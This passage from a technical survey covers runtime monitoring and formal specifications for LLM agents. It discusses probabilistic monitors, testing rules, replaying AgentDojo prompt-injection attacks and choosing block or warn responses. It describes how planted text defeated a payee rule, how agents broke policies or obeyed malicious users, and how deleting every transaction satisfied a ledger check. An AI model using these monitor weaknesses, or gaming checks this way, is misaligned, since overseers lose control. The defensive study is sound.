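The first paper also combined contracts for two agents that must both comply by multiplying their probabilities, assuming that their failures are independent. The second paper tested this assumption in a preregistered experiment of 18,000 missions in which one agent hands work to another and a fixed program does the scoring. When both agents used the same model, Mistral Small 24B, both failed on 90% of the missions on which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between the agents' failures. Using one from another vendor made no further significant difference.

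Shared failures make a pair of agents more reliable than independence would predict when both have to comply, but less reliable when one is there to catch the other's mistakes. Each agent complied on about 61% of missions, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.39² = 15%. The measured overlap implies about 37%, barely below the 39% failure rate of a single agent. A shop that uses one copy of a model to check another copy's refunds should measure how often both miss the same violation.

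Without the assumption, the guaranteed probability that all agents comply can be zero. For example, if four agents each comply 75% of the time and their failures never coincide, there is always one agent failing. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range of possible values by measuring how often groups of agents succeed on the same missions. In their data for four agents, counts for single agents and pairs guaranteed that all four succeed at least 24.6% of the time. Adding counts for groups of three raised this lower bound to 41.2%.

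### Predicting violations with a learned chain

Sample sizes count whole runs. While a run is in progress, estimating the chance of a later violation requires a model of what the agent tends to do next. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) argues for asking how probable an agent's failure is rather than whether it will fail. Its system learns a probabilistic model while observing the agent.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns such a model from recorded traces. A domain expert chooses a set of predicates, and each combination of their truth values becomes a state. For a household robot, the predicates might be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "ten minutes have passed". The program counts how often each state follows each other state and turns the counts into probabilities. In the paper's example, the traces left the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen"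 184 times, and 31 of those transitions led to a state with the stove on, so the estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or 16.85%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

The refund agent could have a chain with three states. From "pending", it moves to "unsafe" with probability 0.1, moves to "done" with probability 0.6, and stays in "pending" with probability 0.3. Let x be the probability of ever reaching "unsafe" from "pending". The agent either gets there at once or stays put and faces the same odds again:

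x = 0.1 + 0.3x, so x = 0.1/0.7 = 0.143

The probability of staying safe is 0.857. ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ, so it would intervene here at θ = 0.9 but not at θ = 0.7. For a larger chain, a program called a probabilistic model checker solves one such equation per state.

A move that never occurred in the traces would get probability zero, although it may only be rare. Wang and colleagues therefore add one to the count of every move that the expert considers possible. This changes the answer a lot when there are few observations. If the chain above came from ten steps (one to "unsafe", six to "done", three back to "pending"), the adjusted probabilities are 2/13, 7/13 and 4/13, and x rises from 0.143 to 0.222. With a thousand steps in the same proportions, x rises only to 0.144.

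The main experiment with a language model used GPT-4o-mini on simulated household tasks, with each chain learned from 30 traces. After a warning, ProbGuard either stopped the run or added a description of the risk to the prompt so that the agent could reconsider.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
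| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Reconsider, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping runs at random before anything happens would also reduce unsafe runs, but it would reduce completed tasks in the same proportion. At θ = 0.5, ProbGuard kept 69% of the completed tasks and 53% of the unsafe runs, so its predictions were better than chance, but not by a wide margin. The option to reconsider did much better, keeping 80% of the completed tasks and 35% of the unsafe runs. Dantas and colleagues cite this reduction of about 65% in unsafe runs among the main results for runtime monitoring, but it comes from one small model in one simulator.

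Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that contains no language model. It warned of every violation in seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. But the longest warning came at θ = 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At θ = 0.5 it raised one in 75% of them. Only θ = 0.3 produced no false alarms, with warnings that ranged from 0.01 seconds, which is too short to be useful, to 15.84 seconds.

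The probabilities are rough. For estimates within 0.1 of the true value at 95% confidence, Wang and colleagues calculate that they would need 185 to 1,016 traces in the driving scenarios, and 530 to about 100,000 for the stronger guarantee they consider for household tasks. They used 30 in both. The experiments show that a rough chain can still be useful for raising alarms, but its output is too imprecise to report as the agent's failure rate.

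### When the next step depends on forgotten history

A chain has a more basic problem if its states leave out something that affects what the agent does next. Suppose "pending" covers two situations, equally common, and that neither changes into the other during a run:

| Situation within "pending" | To "unsafe" | To "done" | Stays pending | Ever unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor has refused | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.286 |
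| The supervisor has not refused | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Both merged | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.143 |

The merged chain gives every pending run a risk of 14.3%, which is wrong for all of them. With θ = 0.8 it never raises an alarm, although runs after a refusal have only a 71.4% chance of staying safe. More traces would not help, since they would only confirm the 14.3%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover errors in estimating the chain but not errors from a poor choice of states.

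Part of the history is easy to add. For rules with deadlines, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light, ProbGuard pairs each state of the chain with the state of a small automaton that counts down the time left. The refund shop could pair its states with an automaton that records whether an approval has come. This keeps the history that the rule refers to, but the agent's choices may depend on other things. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) models agents as different kinds of automata depending on their memory. A typical language-model agent rereads its whole conversation before each call, so in principle any earlier line can change what it does next. No short list of predicates captures all of that, so it matters in practice how much the missing history changes the risk.

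*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a program find the states. Developers still choose which variables to record, such as the number of files written. The program then builds a decision tree of yes-or-no tests on those variables, and each leaf of the tree becomes a state. At each branch it picks the test with the highest information gain, which is the reduction, in bits, in uncertainty about the agent's next tool call. If the next call is a refund at four of eight recorded moments and an email at the other four, the uncertainty is one bit. A test that separates the two groups perfectly has a gain of one bit, and a test that leaves both halves evenly mixed has a gain of zero.

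Predicting the next tool is convenient because it needs no outcome labels, but it can miss the distinction that matters. In the refund run, the agent refunds an approved order at step 3 and an unapproved one at step 5. The next tool is the same before both steps, so testing for approval does not improve the prediction there, and the two moments can end up in the same state.

The second part of the design would repair states that are too coarse. For example, an approval may lead to a refund in one run, and a refusal to an email in another. If the tree merges the approval and the refusal into "reply received", the model contains a path from refusal to refund that no run took. When the model checker reports such a path, the program searches the recorded runs for it and, if no run took it, splits the state where the path departs from the recorded behaviour. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement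 Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) develops this kind of refinement for probabilistic models that are fully known. Here the program has only a log, and a path missing from the log may still be possible. If an agent refunds after a refusal once in 1,000 runs, a log of 200 runs has an 82% chance of missing that path, and the split would then remove a dangerous path that the agent can take from the model.

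In the January 2026 version, Koohestani and colleagues had not yet implemented this repair step. Their prototype builds the first tree, estimates the probabilities and queries a model checker. It leaves the choice of tool open, so it computes ranges over all possible ways of choosing. It supports two best-case figures, the highest possible probability of success and the lowest possible probability of failure. A high minimum probability of failure is a serious warning, but a low one doesn't show that the agent is safe, because the agent may choose its tools badly.

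The only test was a toy example with 1,000 randomly generated sequences of file operations and another 1,000 with planted anomalies. The prototype detected runs of abnormal length and runs with an odd balance of reading and writing, but it also raised many false alarms about the balance. *ATLAS* (2026) instead has a language model guide the choice of states before a program learns the probabilities. That could add distinctions such as "refused", which the next tool call doesn't reveal, but someone would still have to check that the states predict risk.

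### Success and compliance over four attempts

Xiao and colleagues measured repeated behaviour directly, using 4,464 traces from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, in which four models from the first half of 2025 attempted each task four times. They checked each trace against the 37 policy rules that their contracts could decide. The table gives the share of tasks on which all four attempts reached the right outcome, on which all four avoided violations, and on which all four did both.

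| Model | Domain | All four successful | All four free of violations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | Retail | 59.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | Airline | 36.0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Telecom | 25.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Retail | 52.6% | 88.6% | 46.5% |
| | Airline | 40.0% | 42.0% | 28.0% |
| | Telecom | 19.3% | 16.7% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Retail | 38.6% | 23.7% | 13.2% |
| | Airline | 26.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
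| | Telecom | 17.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Retail | 45.6% | 92.1% | 41.2% |
| | Airline | 38.0% | 64.0% | 30.0% |
| | Telecom | 26.3% | 14.9% | 12.3% |

The zeros for Claude 3.7 come largely from the rule against combining text with a tool call. Without that rule, its "both" figure in retail is 59%, which moves it from last place to first. So the ranking of the models depends on whether a shop cares about literal compliance with that rule.

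That doesn't account for the other results in the table. In telecom, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful runs. GPT-4.1-mini completed 38.6% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 13.2% without a violation.

The relationship between success and compliance also differs by domain. If the two were independent, GPT-4.1's joint rate in retail would be 0.526 × 0.886 = 46.6%, almost exactly the 46.5% observed. In airline, multiplying the separate rates gives 16.8%, which understates the observed 28.0%, so the airline tasks that GPT-4.1 completed reliably tended to be those on which it also followed the rules.

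Requiring four good attempts is much stricter than requiring one, but it is weak evidence about any single task. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of its runs on a task will complete four attempts without breaking it 66% of the time. At 95% confidence, four clean attempts rule out only violation rates above 53%. The benchmark's percentages describe how consistent a model was across its tasks. A shop that wants to know how often the agent refunds an unapproved order has to run that case several hundred times.

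## Testing whether a specification flags the right runs

A violation rate measured over 300 runs is misleading if the formula is wrong, and adding runs won't help because the same formula is applied to each one. A monitor also gives the same verdict every time it reads the same trace, which can make a bad rule look reliable. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which enforces logical rules on tool calls, warns that a deterministic policy is not necessarily correct, and asks for mutation tests and scenarios written by independent authors.

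Rereading a formula is a weak test of whether it flags the right runs. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) documented misconceptions about temporal logic among researchers as well as learners. Example traces are more dependable, because the specification's author can decide, without reading the formula, whether each one should be flagged.

### Traces with known verdicts

The simplest test is a short invented trace, paired with the verdict it ought to get. Four traces already cover a good deal of the approval clause:

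| Trace | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| approval of $150 for A17, refund of $150 on A17 | pass |
| refund of $150 on A17, approval of $150 for A17 | violation |
| refund of exactly $100, no approval | pass |
| a question about opening hours, nothing else | pass |

The third trace fails if the formula has ≥ instead of >, and the fourth fails if it uses the strong "until". Traces that should pass are easy to neglect, but without them a formula that rejects every run would get a perfect score. The person who sets the expected verdicts should know the policy but not have seen the formula, because the formula's author will probably repeat any misreading of the policy in the tests.

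*AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) builds such traces into the automatic tests that a Java program must pass before release. A test succeeds when the checker gives the expected verdict, so rejecting a bad trace counts as a success. The collection has 55 invented cases, 30 with a planted fault and 25 that should pass. Ten of the 25 check for overly strict rules. In one, the agent makes an extra read between two required steps, and in another it repeats a read that no rule limits.

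The checker classified all 55 traces correctly, which Gupta presents as coverage of the test collection, not as accuracy in production. No live model produced the traces, and they are not a sample of any larger set of runs, so catching all 30 faults gives no detection rate for real faults. Comparing the checker's three layers doesn't help either. They check for permitted calls, support in the tool results and the order of steps, and the collection contains ten faults for each layer that only that layer can detect. Each layer alone therefore scores 35 of 55 by design.

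When a test starts failing after a change, Gupta advises against automatically saving the new verdict as the expected one, because nobody could then tell an approved change from a regression.

### Small changes to a good trace

Mutation produces more test cases from one good trace. The tester changes a single detail and decides whether the verdict should change with it. An earlier section described this technique as a test of the monitoring engine, but it works equally well on the formula. Start from a run in which the agent looks up A17, gets approval for $150, refunds $150 and sends the email. The table compares the first attempt at the approval clause ("some approval came earlier") with the version that matches the order and the amount:

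| Change | Right verdict | First attempt | Order and amount matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the approval | violation | violation | violation |
| Move the approval after the refund | violation | violation | violation |
| Make the approval name B22 | violation | **pass** | violation |
| Cut the approval to $140 | violation | **pass** | violation |
| Add a second lookup | pass | pass | pass |
| Issue the refund twice | violation, if an approval covers one refund | **pass** | **pass** |

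Deleting and reordering events would not have exposed the B22 mistake. The tester has to alter each argument the policy mentions, and repeat events as well as delete them.

A set of mutations also becomes less informative once a specification has been repaired against it. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested programs that check whether an agent has finished its work properly. The code that generated the faulty versions could not consult these checks, so it could not favour faults they already caught. After the researchers used the faults to repair the checks, the checks accepted none of 209 damaging mutations. The researchers then froze the checks and applied a new family of mutations, of which the checks accepted 23.3%. The earlier zero showed only that the first family could no longer reveal gaps in the checks. A team testing formulas can therefore keep a few kinds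 of mutation unused until it considers the specification finished.

### Rules that never trigger

A rule whose trigger never occurs passes every run vacuously. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant were the first to define this formally, in 1994, and called it antecedent failure.

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a way to find traces that pass a rule vacuously. Alongside G(refund → F email), the tester checks G ¬refund, which holds when a trace contains no refunds. Any trace that satisfies the second formula passes the first vacuously. Doing this for every rule over a month of logs shows which rules the agent never triggered.

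Some of the rules that never fired will be fine. One of Kekatos and colleagues' five generic rules covers switching off a protection, and it never fired on AgentDojo because none of the suites has a tool for that. Other rules will have stayed silent because they contain a misspelled tool name. Comparing the monitor's events with the raw log separates the two cases. If the log has 400 refund calls and the monitor received no refund events, the abstraction or the predicate is broken.

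The same count can reveal a rule that triggers too rarely. Suppose the abstraction recognises order numbers like A17 but not AB-1042. The monitor might then detect only 380 of the 400 refunds, and the search for rules that never trigger would miss the problem because the rule still triggers. Bhardwaj and colleagues report a real case of this in a check for invented legal citations. The program built its search pattern from a list of known law reports, so it missed an invented citation to a report that was not on the list, and the document passed.

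That check was one of 47 in the researchers' own catalogue that accepted work because what they were meant to check was absent. All 47 had passed review and shipped. Another was for a task in which an agent had to repair a set of accounts. It required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger satisfies both, so the quickest way to pass was to delete all the transactions. The researchers fixed the check by also requiring that the original transactions still be there.

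### Rules that cannot all hold

Formulas that each pass their own tests can still be impossible to obey together. Suppose the refund shop has these four rules:

1. The agent emails the customer during the session: F email
2. No email goes out before an approval: ¬email W approval
3. On the night shift, no approvals take place: G ¬approval
4. Refunds never exceed the price.

At night, any two of the first three rules can hold together, but all three can't. They form a minimal unsatisfiable core, which *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas* (2024) defines as an unsatisfiable subset of the formulas that becomes satisfiable if any one of them is removed. Rule 4 is not in the core, so whoever resolves the conflict can ignore it. A simple way to find a core is to remove each formula in turn and put it back only if the remaining ones have become satisfiable. *Computing unsatisfiable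 cores for LTLf specifications* (Roveri, Di Ciccio and colleagues, 2022) provides four algorithms that are more sophisticated.

ContrAgent runs this check on its whole library, checking whether any trace satisfies the assumptions and guarantees of all contracts at once. To handle numbers correctly, it adds facts such as that "at most five calls" rules out "more than seven calls". If no such trace exists, it lists every minimal core, because repairing one conflict may leave others. Xiao and colleagues report a core as a conflict only if its assumptions can hold together. For example, if one contract assumes that the price service works and another assumes that it is down, they never apply at the same time, so their guarantees can't clash.

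This test can miss a conflict when a run satisfies a rule vacuously, meaning that the rule's trigger never occurs. For example, a run that contains only a lookup satisfies both "an email follows every refund", G(refund → F email), and "the agent sends no email", G ¬email. The pair therefore has no unsatisfiable core, yet the agent can't make a refund without breaking one of the rules. Adding F refund, which requires a refund to happen, makes the set unsatisfiable and exposes the conflict. The check is therefore worth repeating with each rule's trigger required to occur.

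Conflicts between rules are easier to find when each rule applies to a single event. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that either allow or refuse an event. Two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions and some event meets the conditions of both, and the checker returns that event as a witness. If one rule allows emails to managers and another forbids sending confidential data outside the company, the witness might be an email that sends a confidential file to a manager at another firm. A policy owner can decide whether to allow that email without reading either formula.

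Their system also checks each proposed rule change for regressions. It keeps labelled events that the old rules decided correctly and counts how many the new rules get wrong. Whenever a team edits a formula, it can run the same check on stored traces and read the verdicts that changed.

### Replaying recorded attacks

All the tests so far use cases that somebody thought of. Replay applies the specification to recorded runs whose labels come from another source. In AgentDojo, each attacked run combines a user's task with an attacker's task hidden in the data that the agent reads. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that the benchmark's task-specific tests of the final state and the tool calls determine whether the attack succeeded.

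Kekatos and colleagues replayed the recorded runs of GPT-4o (2024) without any defence. Each of their five generic rules requires an approval before one class of risky action. At least one rule fired on 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and on 36 of the 123 benign runs with no attack (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%).

These figures measure less temporal reasoning than the formulas suggest. Each rule reports a violation when

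risky action ∧ ¬O approval

AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so the condition that an action lacked approval is always met, and the monitor only checks whether the agent took a risky type of action. The researchers say that a list of keywords would give the same verdicts. Legitimate tasks may also involve risky types of action, such as sending an email or paying a bill, so detections and false alarms tend to rise together.

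The results for the four task suites show this clearly:

| Suite | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, the rules catch nearly every attack because they flag nearly every run. They separate attacks from ordinary work best in the Slack suite and barely do so in travel, where few actions belong to the risky types. The overall rate of 70.1% depends on how many successful attacks each suite contributes, so it is not a good estimate for a bank or a travel agency. The rates also vary by model. Across 22 models without defences, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of benign runs.

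The same rules flagged 347 of STAC's 483 attack chains (71.8%). That collection contains no harmless chains, so the result doesn't measure false alarms, and a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%.

A more specific rule can use the history that AgentDojo records. In the banking comparison mentioned earlier, flagging only transfers to unfamiliar payees, instead of all transfers, cut the rate of firing on benign runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The ratio of the detection rate to the benign firing rate rose from 1.80 to 2.92, so an alarm from the payee rule is better evidence of an attack.

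The drop in benign firing comes from only 25 runs, of which the old rule flagged 11 and the new payee rule flagged 6. The evidence is firmer across 700 benign banking runs pooled from many models, where the new rule flagged 75 fewer runs. The researchers also report an extremely small p-value for this reduction, but the new rule could not have flagged more runs, because it only adds a condition to the old one. The data are useful for measuring how many false alarms the new rule removed and how many attacks it no longer flags.

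A better rule also helps less when it runs beside cruder ones. With the payee rule and a similar rule for email recipients in the full set, the share of benign runs flagged across all models and all four suites fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because many benign runs still set off another rule.

### How many alarms are real

Attacked runs outnumber benign ones in the AgentDojo recordings by 54 to 1, so 58% of all the runs that the generic rules flagged were successful attacks. A deployed agent will see far fewer attacks. Suppose 1% of its 10,000 runs are harmful, and the rates for GPT-4o carry over:

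| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless | 2,901 | 6,999 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,971 | 7,029 | 10,000 |

Only 70 of about 2,970 alarms are real, or one in 42. At two minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need 99 hours to check them all, and 30 harmful runs would still go unnoticed. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using the generic rules to choose which runs people should review, not to block actions. Even reviewing the flagged runs may be too much work when harmful runs are this rare.

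If detection stayed the same, the benign firing rate would have to fall to 0.7% for half the alarms to be real. AgentDojo's 123 benign runs are too few to confirm that rate. Even if a specification flagged none of them, its firing rate could still be as high as 2.4% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.7% would take 427 benign runs without an alarm, and those runs should come from the agent's own work.

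A specification may also wrongly flag fewer harmless runs in a benchmark than in real work. *AgentDyn* (2026) criticises existing security benchmarks because their user tasks are too simple and the data the agent reads contains no helpful instructions. In an office, a colleague's email may legitimately ask the agent to send a file to someone new. A rule against sending files to unfamiliar recipients would flag that run, and a benchmark without such emails would underestimate how often the rule flags harmless runs.

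The label "benign" in these recordings means only that nobody attacked the run. The agent may still have made a mistake that should be flagged, so it is worth reading a sample of the flagged benign runs before counting them all as false alarms.

### ContrAgent's replay of AgentDojo

Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo runs from 22 models and found that ContrAgent's contracts reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.8% on ordinary tasks. The contracts stopped 71% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, almost the same share as the generic rules flagged on GPT-4o, but with far fewer false alarms. If 1% of runs were harmful, as before, about 71 of every 150 alarms would be real.

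Much of that advantage probably comes from information that a deployed monitor would lack. ContrAgent blocks a call that changes something if the call's target, such as a payee, came from a tool's output, was not named by the user, and is outside the task's set of legitimate targets. The contracts' writers had no knowledge of the attacks, but the researchers took the set of legitimate targets from the suite's starting data and the reference solution for each harmless task. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the reference solution already contains the right payee. A new request from a real customer would have no reference solution.

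A stronger variant reduced attack success to 1.7%, with 0.3% false positives. It learned its contracts from the recorded attacks, including the attackers' addresses and the text they planted. The researchers scored it on those same attacks, which they call an in-sample diagnostic. Recognising an old attacker's address is little help against a new attacker, so 5.3% is the figure to compare with other methods.

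Two of ContrAgent's three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, the company whose open-source runtime ContrAgent's implementation is derived from. An independent replay, using contracts written by someone else and no reference solutions, would be a useful check.

Both replays also depend on the benchmark's attacks and labels. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found flawed success metrics, implementation bugs and weak attacks in several agent security benchmarks. Agent Security Bench, for example, counts any call to an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even a harmless one. On AgentDojo, a simple filter that removes suspicious text from tool results reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 57.7% to zero. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks are too easy and need attacks that adapt to the defence. A specification that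 does well on AgentDojo may therefore do worse against an attacker who has studied the specification.

### Where a trusted value came from

A property may give the wrong result if it relies on text that an attacker can write. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check self-attested if the party being checked supplies the value that the check examines. Requiring the value to be present doesn't help, because the party does supply one. The check has to use a value the party can't control.

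The first version of the payee rule had this fault. It treated a payee as known if earlier text contained the account number in a field labelled as recipient or sender, and an attacker can plant such a field. Accepting only text from tool results would not fix this, because planted text can reach the agent inside tool results too. The rule for email recipients already had that restriction, and the researchers' planted text defeated it in 99.0% of the runs it had flagged.

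A real record, unlike a planted one, is returned in response to a query. The repair by Kekatos and colleagues, described earlier, therefore accepts a payee only as the answer to a lookup that the agent issued.

With the repair, planted text cleared none of the 403 banking runs and 203 office runs that the original rules had flagged. The repair didn't change detection or benign firing on the unaltered recordings, so only a test with an adversary could show that the repaired rules were better.

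That test was narrow because it used the same kinds of planted text that had exposed the fault, and it added them to finished recordings, so no attacker could study the new rule and respond. The researchers say the repair would not stop an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or who controls the tool being queried. Even a tool the attacker doesn't control can return a record that the attacker put in the database earlier.

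Three further proposed conditions would require a trusted contact to date from before the session, an approval to name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee to be explicitly confirmed. AgentDojo doesn't record the fields these conditions need, so nobody has yet measured on its runs how many attacks they would stop or how many ordinary payments they would delay.

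## Using verdicts to block, correct or train an agent

At step 5 of the refund run, the agent proposes a $150 refund on order B22 without a supervisor's approval. If the monitor checks the call before the tool executes it, the shop can still stop the refund. Someone must decide in advance what the software does when the monitor detects a violation.

### Choosing a response

| Response | What happens to the B22 refund | Main drawback |
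|---|---|---|
| Log | It goes out, and somebody reads the report later. | The money has gone. |
| Warn and allow a retry | The first attempt fails with a message. If the agent repeats the call, it goes out. | An agent that insists gets its way. |
| Block | It never goes out, and the agent carries on. | A false alarm stops legitimate work. |
| Redirect | The software requests an approval instead. | Somebody must define a safe alternative for each rule. |
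| Ask a person | It waits for a supervisor. | People are slow and tire of false alarms. |
| Constrain the model | The model has to write a different call. | It works best with access to the model's token probabilities. |

The choice depends mainly on how often the rule is wrong and how much harm a missed violation does. The five generic approval rules flagged 29.3% of harmless GPT-4o runs on AgentDojo, which may be tolerable for logging but not for blocking. Blocking suits the approval clause that includes the order number and amount, because it should rarely flag a proper refund and a wrong refund is hard to recover. ProbGuard's early warnings allow a response before anything has gone wrong, but they add false alarms.

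Blocking can also do harm. Elkoussy and Perez point out that stopping an agent in the middle of a multi-step transaction may leave the system in an inconsistent state. Suppose the agent cancels order B22 and the monitor then blocks the refund. The customer now has neither the goods nor the money. Requiring the approval before the cancellation would be better, because the monitor could then stop the agent while the order is still intact.

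In ContrAgent, each contract specifies the response to a violation. The default is to block the call, but a contract can also redirect it or escalate to a person. The agent receives a message with the contract's identifier, a short explanation and any action to take instead, such as checking the policy before issuing the refund. ContrAgent also removes the rejected call from the monitored trace. Otherwise, a rule that allows one refund would count the rejected attempt and then block the correct one.

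AgentSpec, a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, makes the response part of the rule. According to Xiao and colleagues, an AgentSpec rule combines an event that triggers it, predicates over the current context, and an enforcement action. In that form, the approval clause could be:

- **Trigger:** the agent proposes a refund.
- **Condition:** the amount is above $100, and no approval for that order covers it.
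- **Response:** block the call and tell the agent to request approval.

An engineer can read such a rule without knowing temporal logic. But the rule has no "eventually" operator, so requiring the agent to do something later takes a second rule with its own trigger, such as the end of the session.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting

In 2000, Fred Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a run and halt it can enforce only safety properties. Xiao and colleagues build on this result. The monitor has to decide from the run so far, so if it halts one run after a certain beginning, it would halt every run with that beginning, whatever came next. Every run it rejects therefore has a beginning that no continuation could make acceptable, which is what defines a safety property.

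Such a monitor therefore cannot enforce "Confirm each refund". After step 3 of the refund run, the agent owes the customer an email but has not violated anything yet. Halting the run there would cause a violation because the email would never be sent, but if the monitor lets the run continue, the agent may still never send it.

The shop can get part of what it wants by blocking the "done" call until every confirmation email has gone out. A monitor can enforce this because the rule depends only on past events. The agent then can't close the session normally with an email outstanding, but the email may still never go out if the session crashes or the agent keeps doing other things.

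ContrAgent supports a stricter version for duties that fall due at once:

G(refund → X email)

After a refund, the agent is told to send the email next, and every other action is rejected. The agent can still stop without sending the email, in which case the contract fails when the session ends.

Guaranteeing that the email goes out requires another program that can send it, which takes more power than halting the agent. For a standard confirmation, the simplest solution is a refund tool that sends the email itself. Whether the clause is satisfied then no longer depends on the agent's choices.

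Halting an agent can't enforce every safety property, and Schneider's result doesn't imply that it can. "The refund goes out within 24 hours of the approval" is a safety property, because nothing can repair a missed deadline, but halting the agent doesn't prevent the deadline from passing. A monitor also can't undo a tool's effects. ContrAgent can withhold a result from the agent if it violates an assumption, but only after the tool has run.

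### Checking a call while the model writes it

Agent-C, the system whose machine-written specifications an earlier section examined, intervenes before the model has finished its turn. With a model whose token probabilities are available, Kamath and colleagues generate each call as follows:

1. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and a program checks the arguments' types.
2. The program looks up any database facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
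3. It adds the proposed call to the trace so far. Z3, a solver that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, then tests whether some continuation of that trace satisfies the specification.
4. If one does, the call goes ahead. If not, the program deletes the text back to the tool's name, and the model writes another call.

The call goes ahead only if Z3 finds such a continuation, so a check that times out counts as a rejection. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the program inserts a harmless call that records the error, and the model reads the error at the next step.

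A refund passes step 3 even if its confirmation email has not been sent, because the email may still follow. When the model writes a final answer instead of a call, Z3 tests whether the trace may end there. If not, the run ends with an error mark. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends without this mark complies with the specification. So Agent-C guarantees that no refund comes before its approval, but it has the same limit Schneider found, because a run that ends in an error can still lack the email.

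Commercial providers don't usually expose all the token probabilities, so for their models the program discards the whole call and prompts the model again. Qwen3-8B can run with either method, and both gave full conformance. Backtracking completed 42.1% of the retail tasks with 359 output tokens per turn, while prompting again completed 36.5% with 600.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The table shows the share of retail tasks that the agent completed without a violation. DynaGuard is a language model that checks each call against the written policy.

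| Model | No guardrail | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 7.2% | 29.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 9.6% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | not tested | not tested | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | not tested | not tested | 73.6% |

Some of the gain arises because the measure gives no credit for runs that break the rules. Without a guardrail, Qwen3-32B kept to the rules in only 37.7% of its retail runs, so it could not have scored higher than that. The stronger models broke fewer rules and had less to gain. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C, at 38.7% against 35.8%. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so the comparison also depends on how well they used another team's language.

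In the 17 retail tasks with a malicious user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in five without restrictions and in none with Agent-C. This is probably the best argument for using enforcement with a strong model. The model complied in 93% of its ordinary retail runs, but that rate is a poor guide to how it behaves with a malicious user.

The checks take time. With Qwen3-32B, an average task took 480 seconds under Agent-C, 409 under AgentSpec and 333 with no guardrail.

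### Warning the agent or ending the run

Elkoussy and Perez compared a lenient and a strict response to the same violations. Their benchmark has twelve kinds of procedure at five levels of difficulty, with six runs each, which gives 360 runs per model in each setting. Seven models worked under three settings:

- **No intervention:** the agent finishes, and the checker scores the trace afterwards.
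- **Block and warn:** the software blocks a violating call and explains why, but lets the identical call through if the agent repeats it.
- **End the run:** the software blocks violating calls and terminates the run after three violations of the same constraint.

The table gives each model's mean compliance score, the weighted share of constraints satisfied.

| Model | No intervention | Block and warn | End the run |
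|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings improved compliance in five of the seven models, and by a lot for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other two, which already had the highest scores, lost a little. Elkoussy and Perez have no firm explanation for when enforcement helps and when it hurts. They write that ending the run was the worst setting for four models, but their figures show this for only three (Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6).

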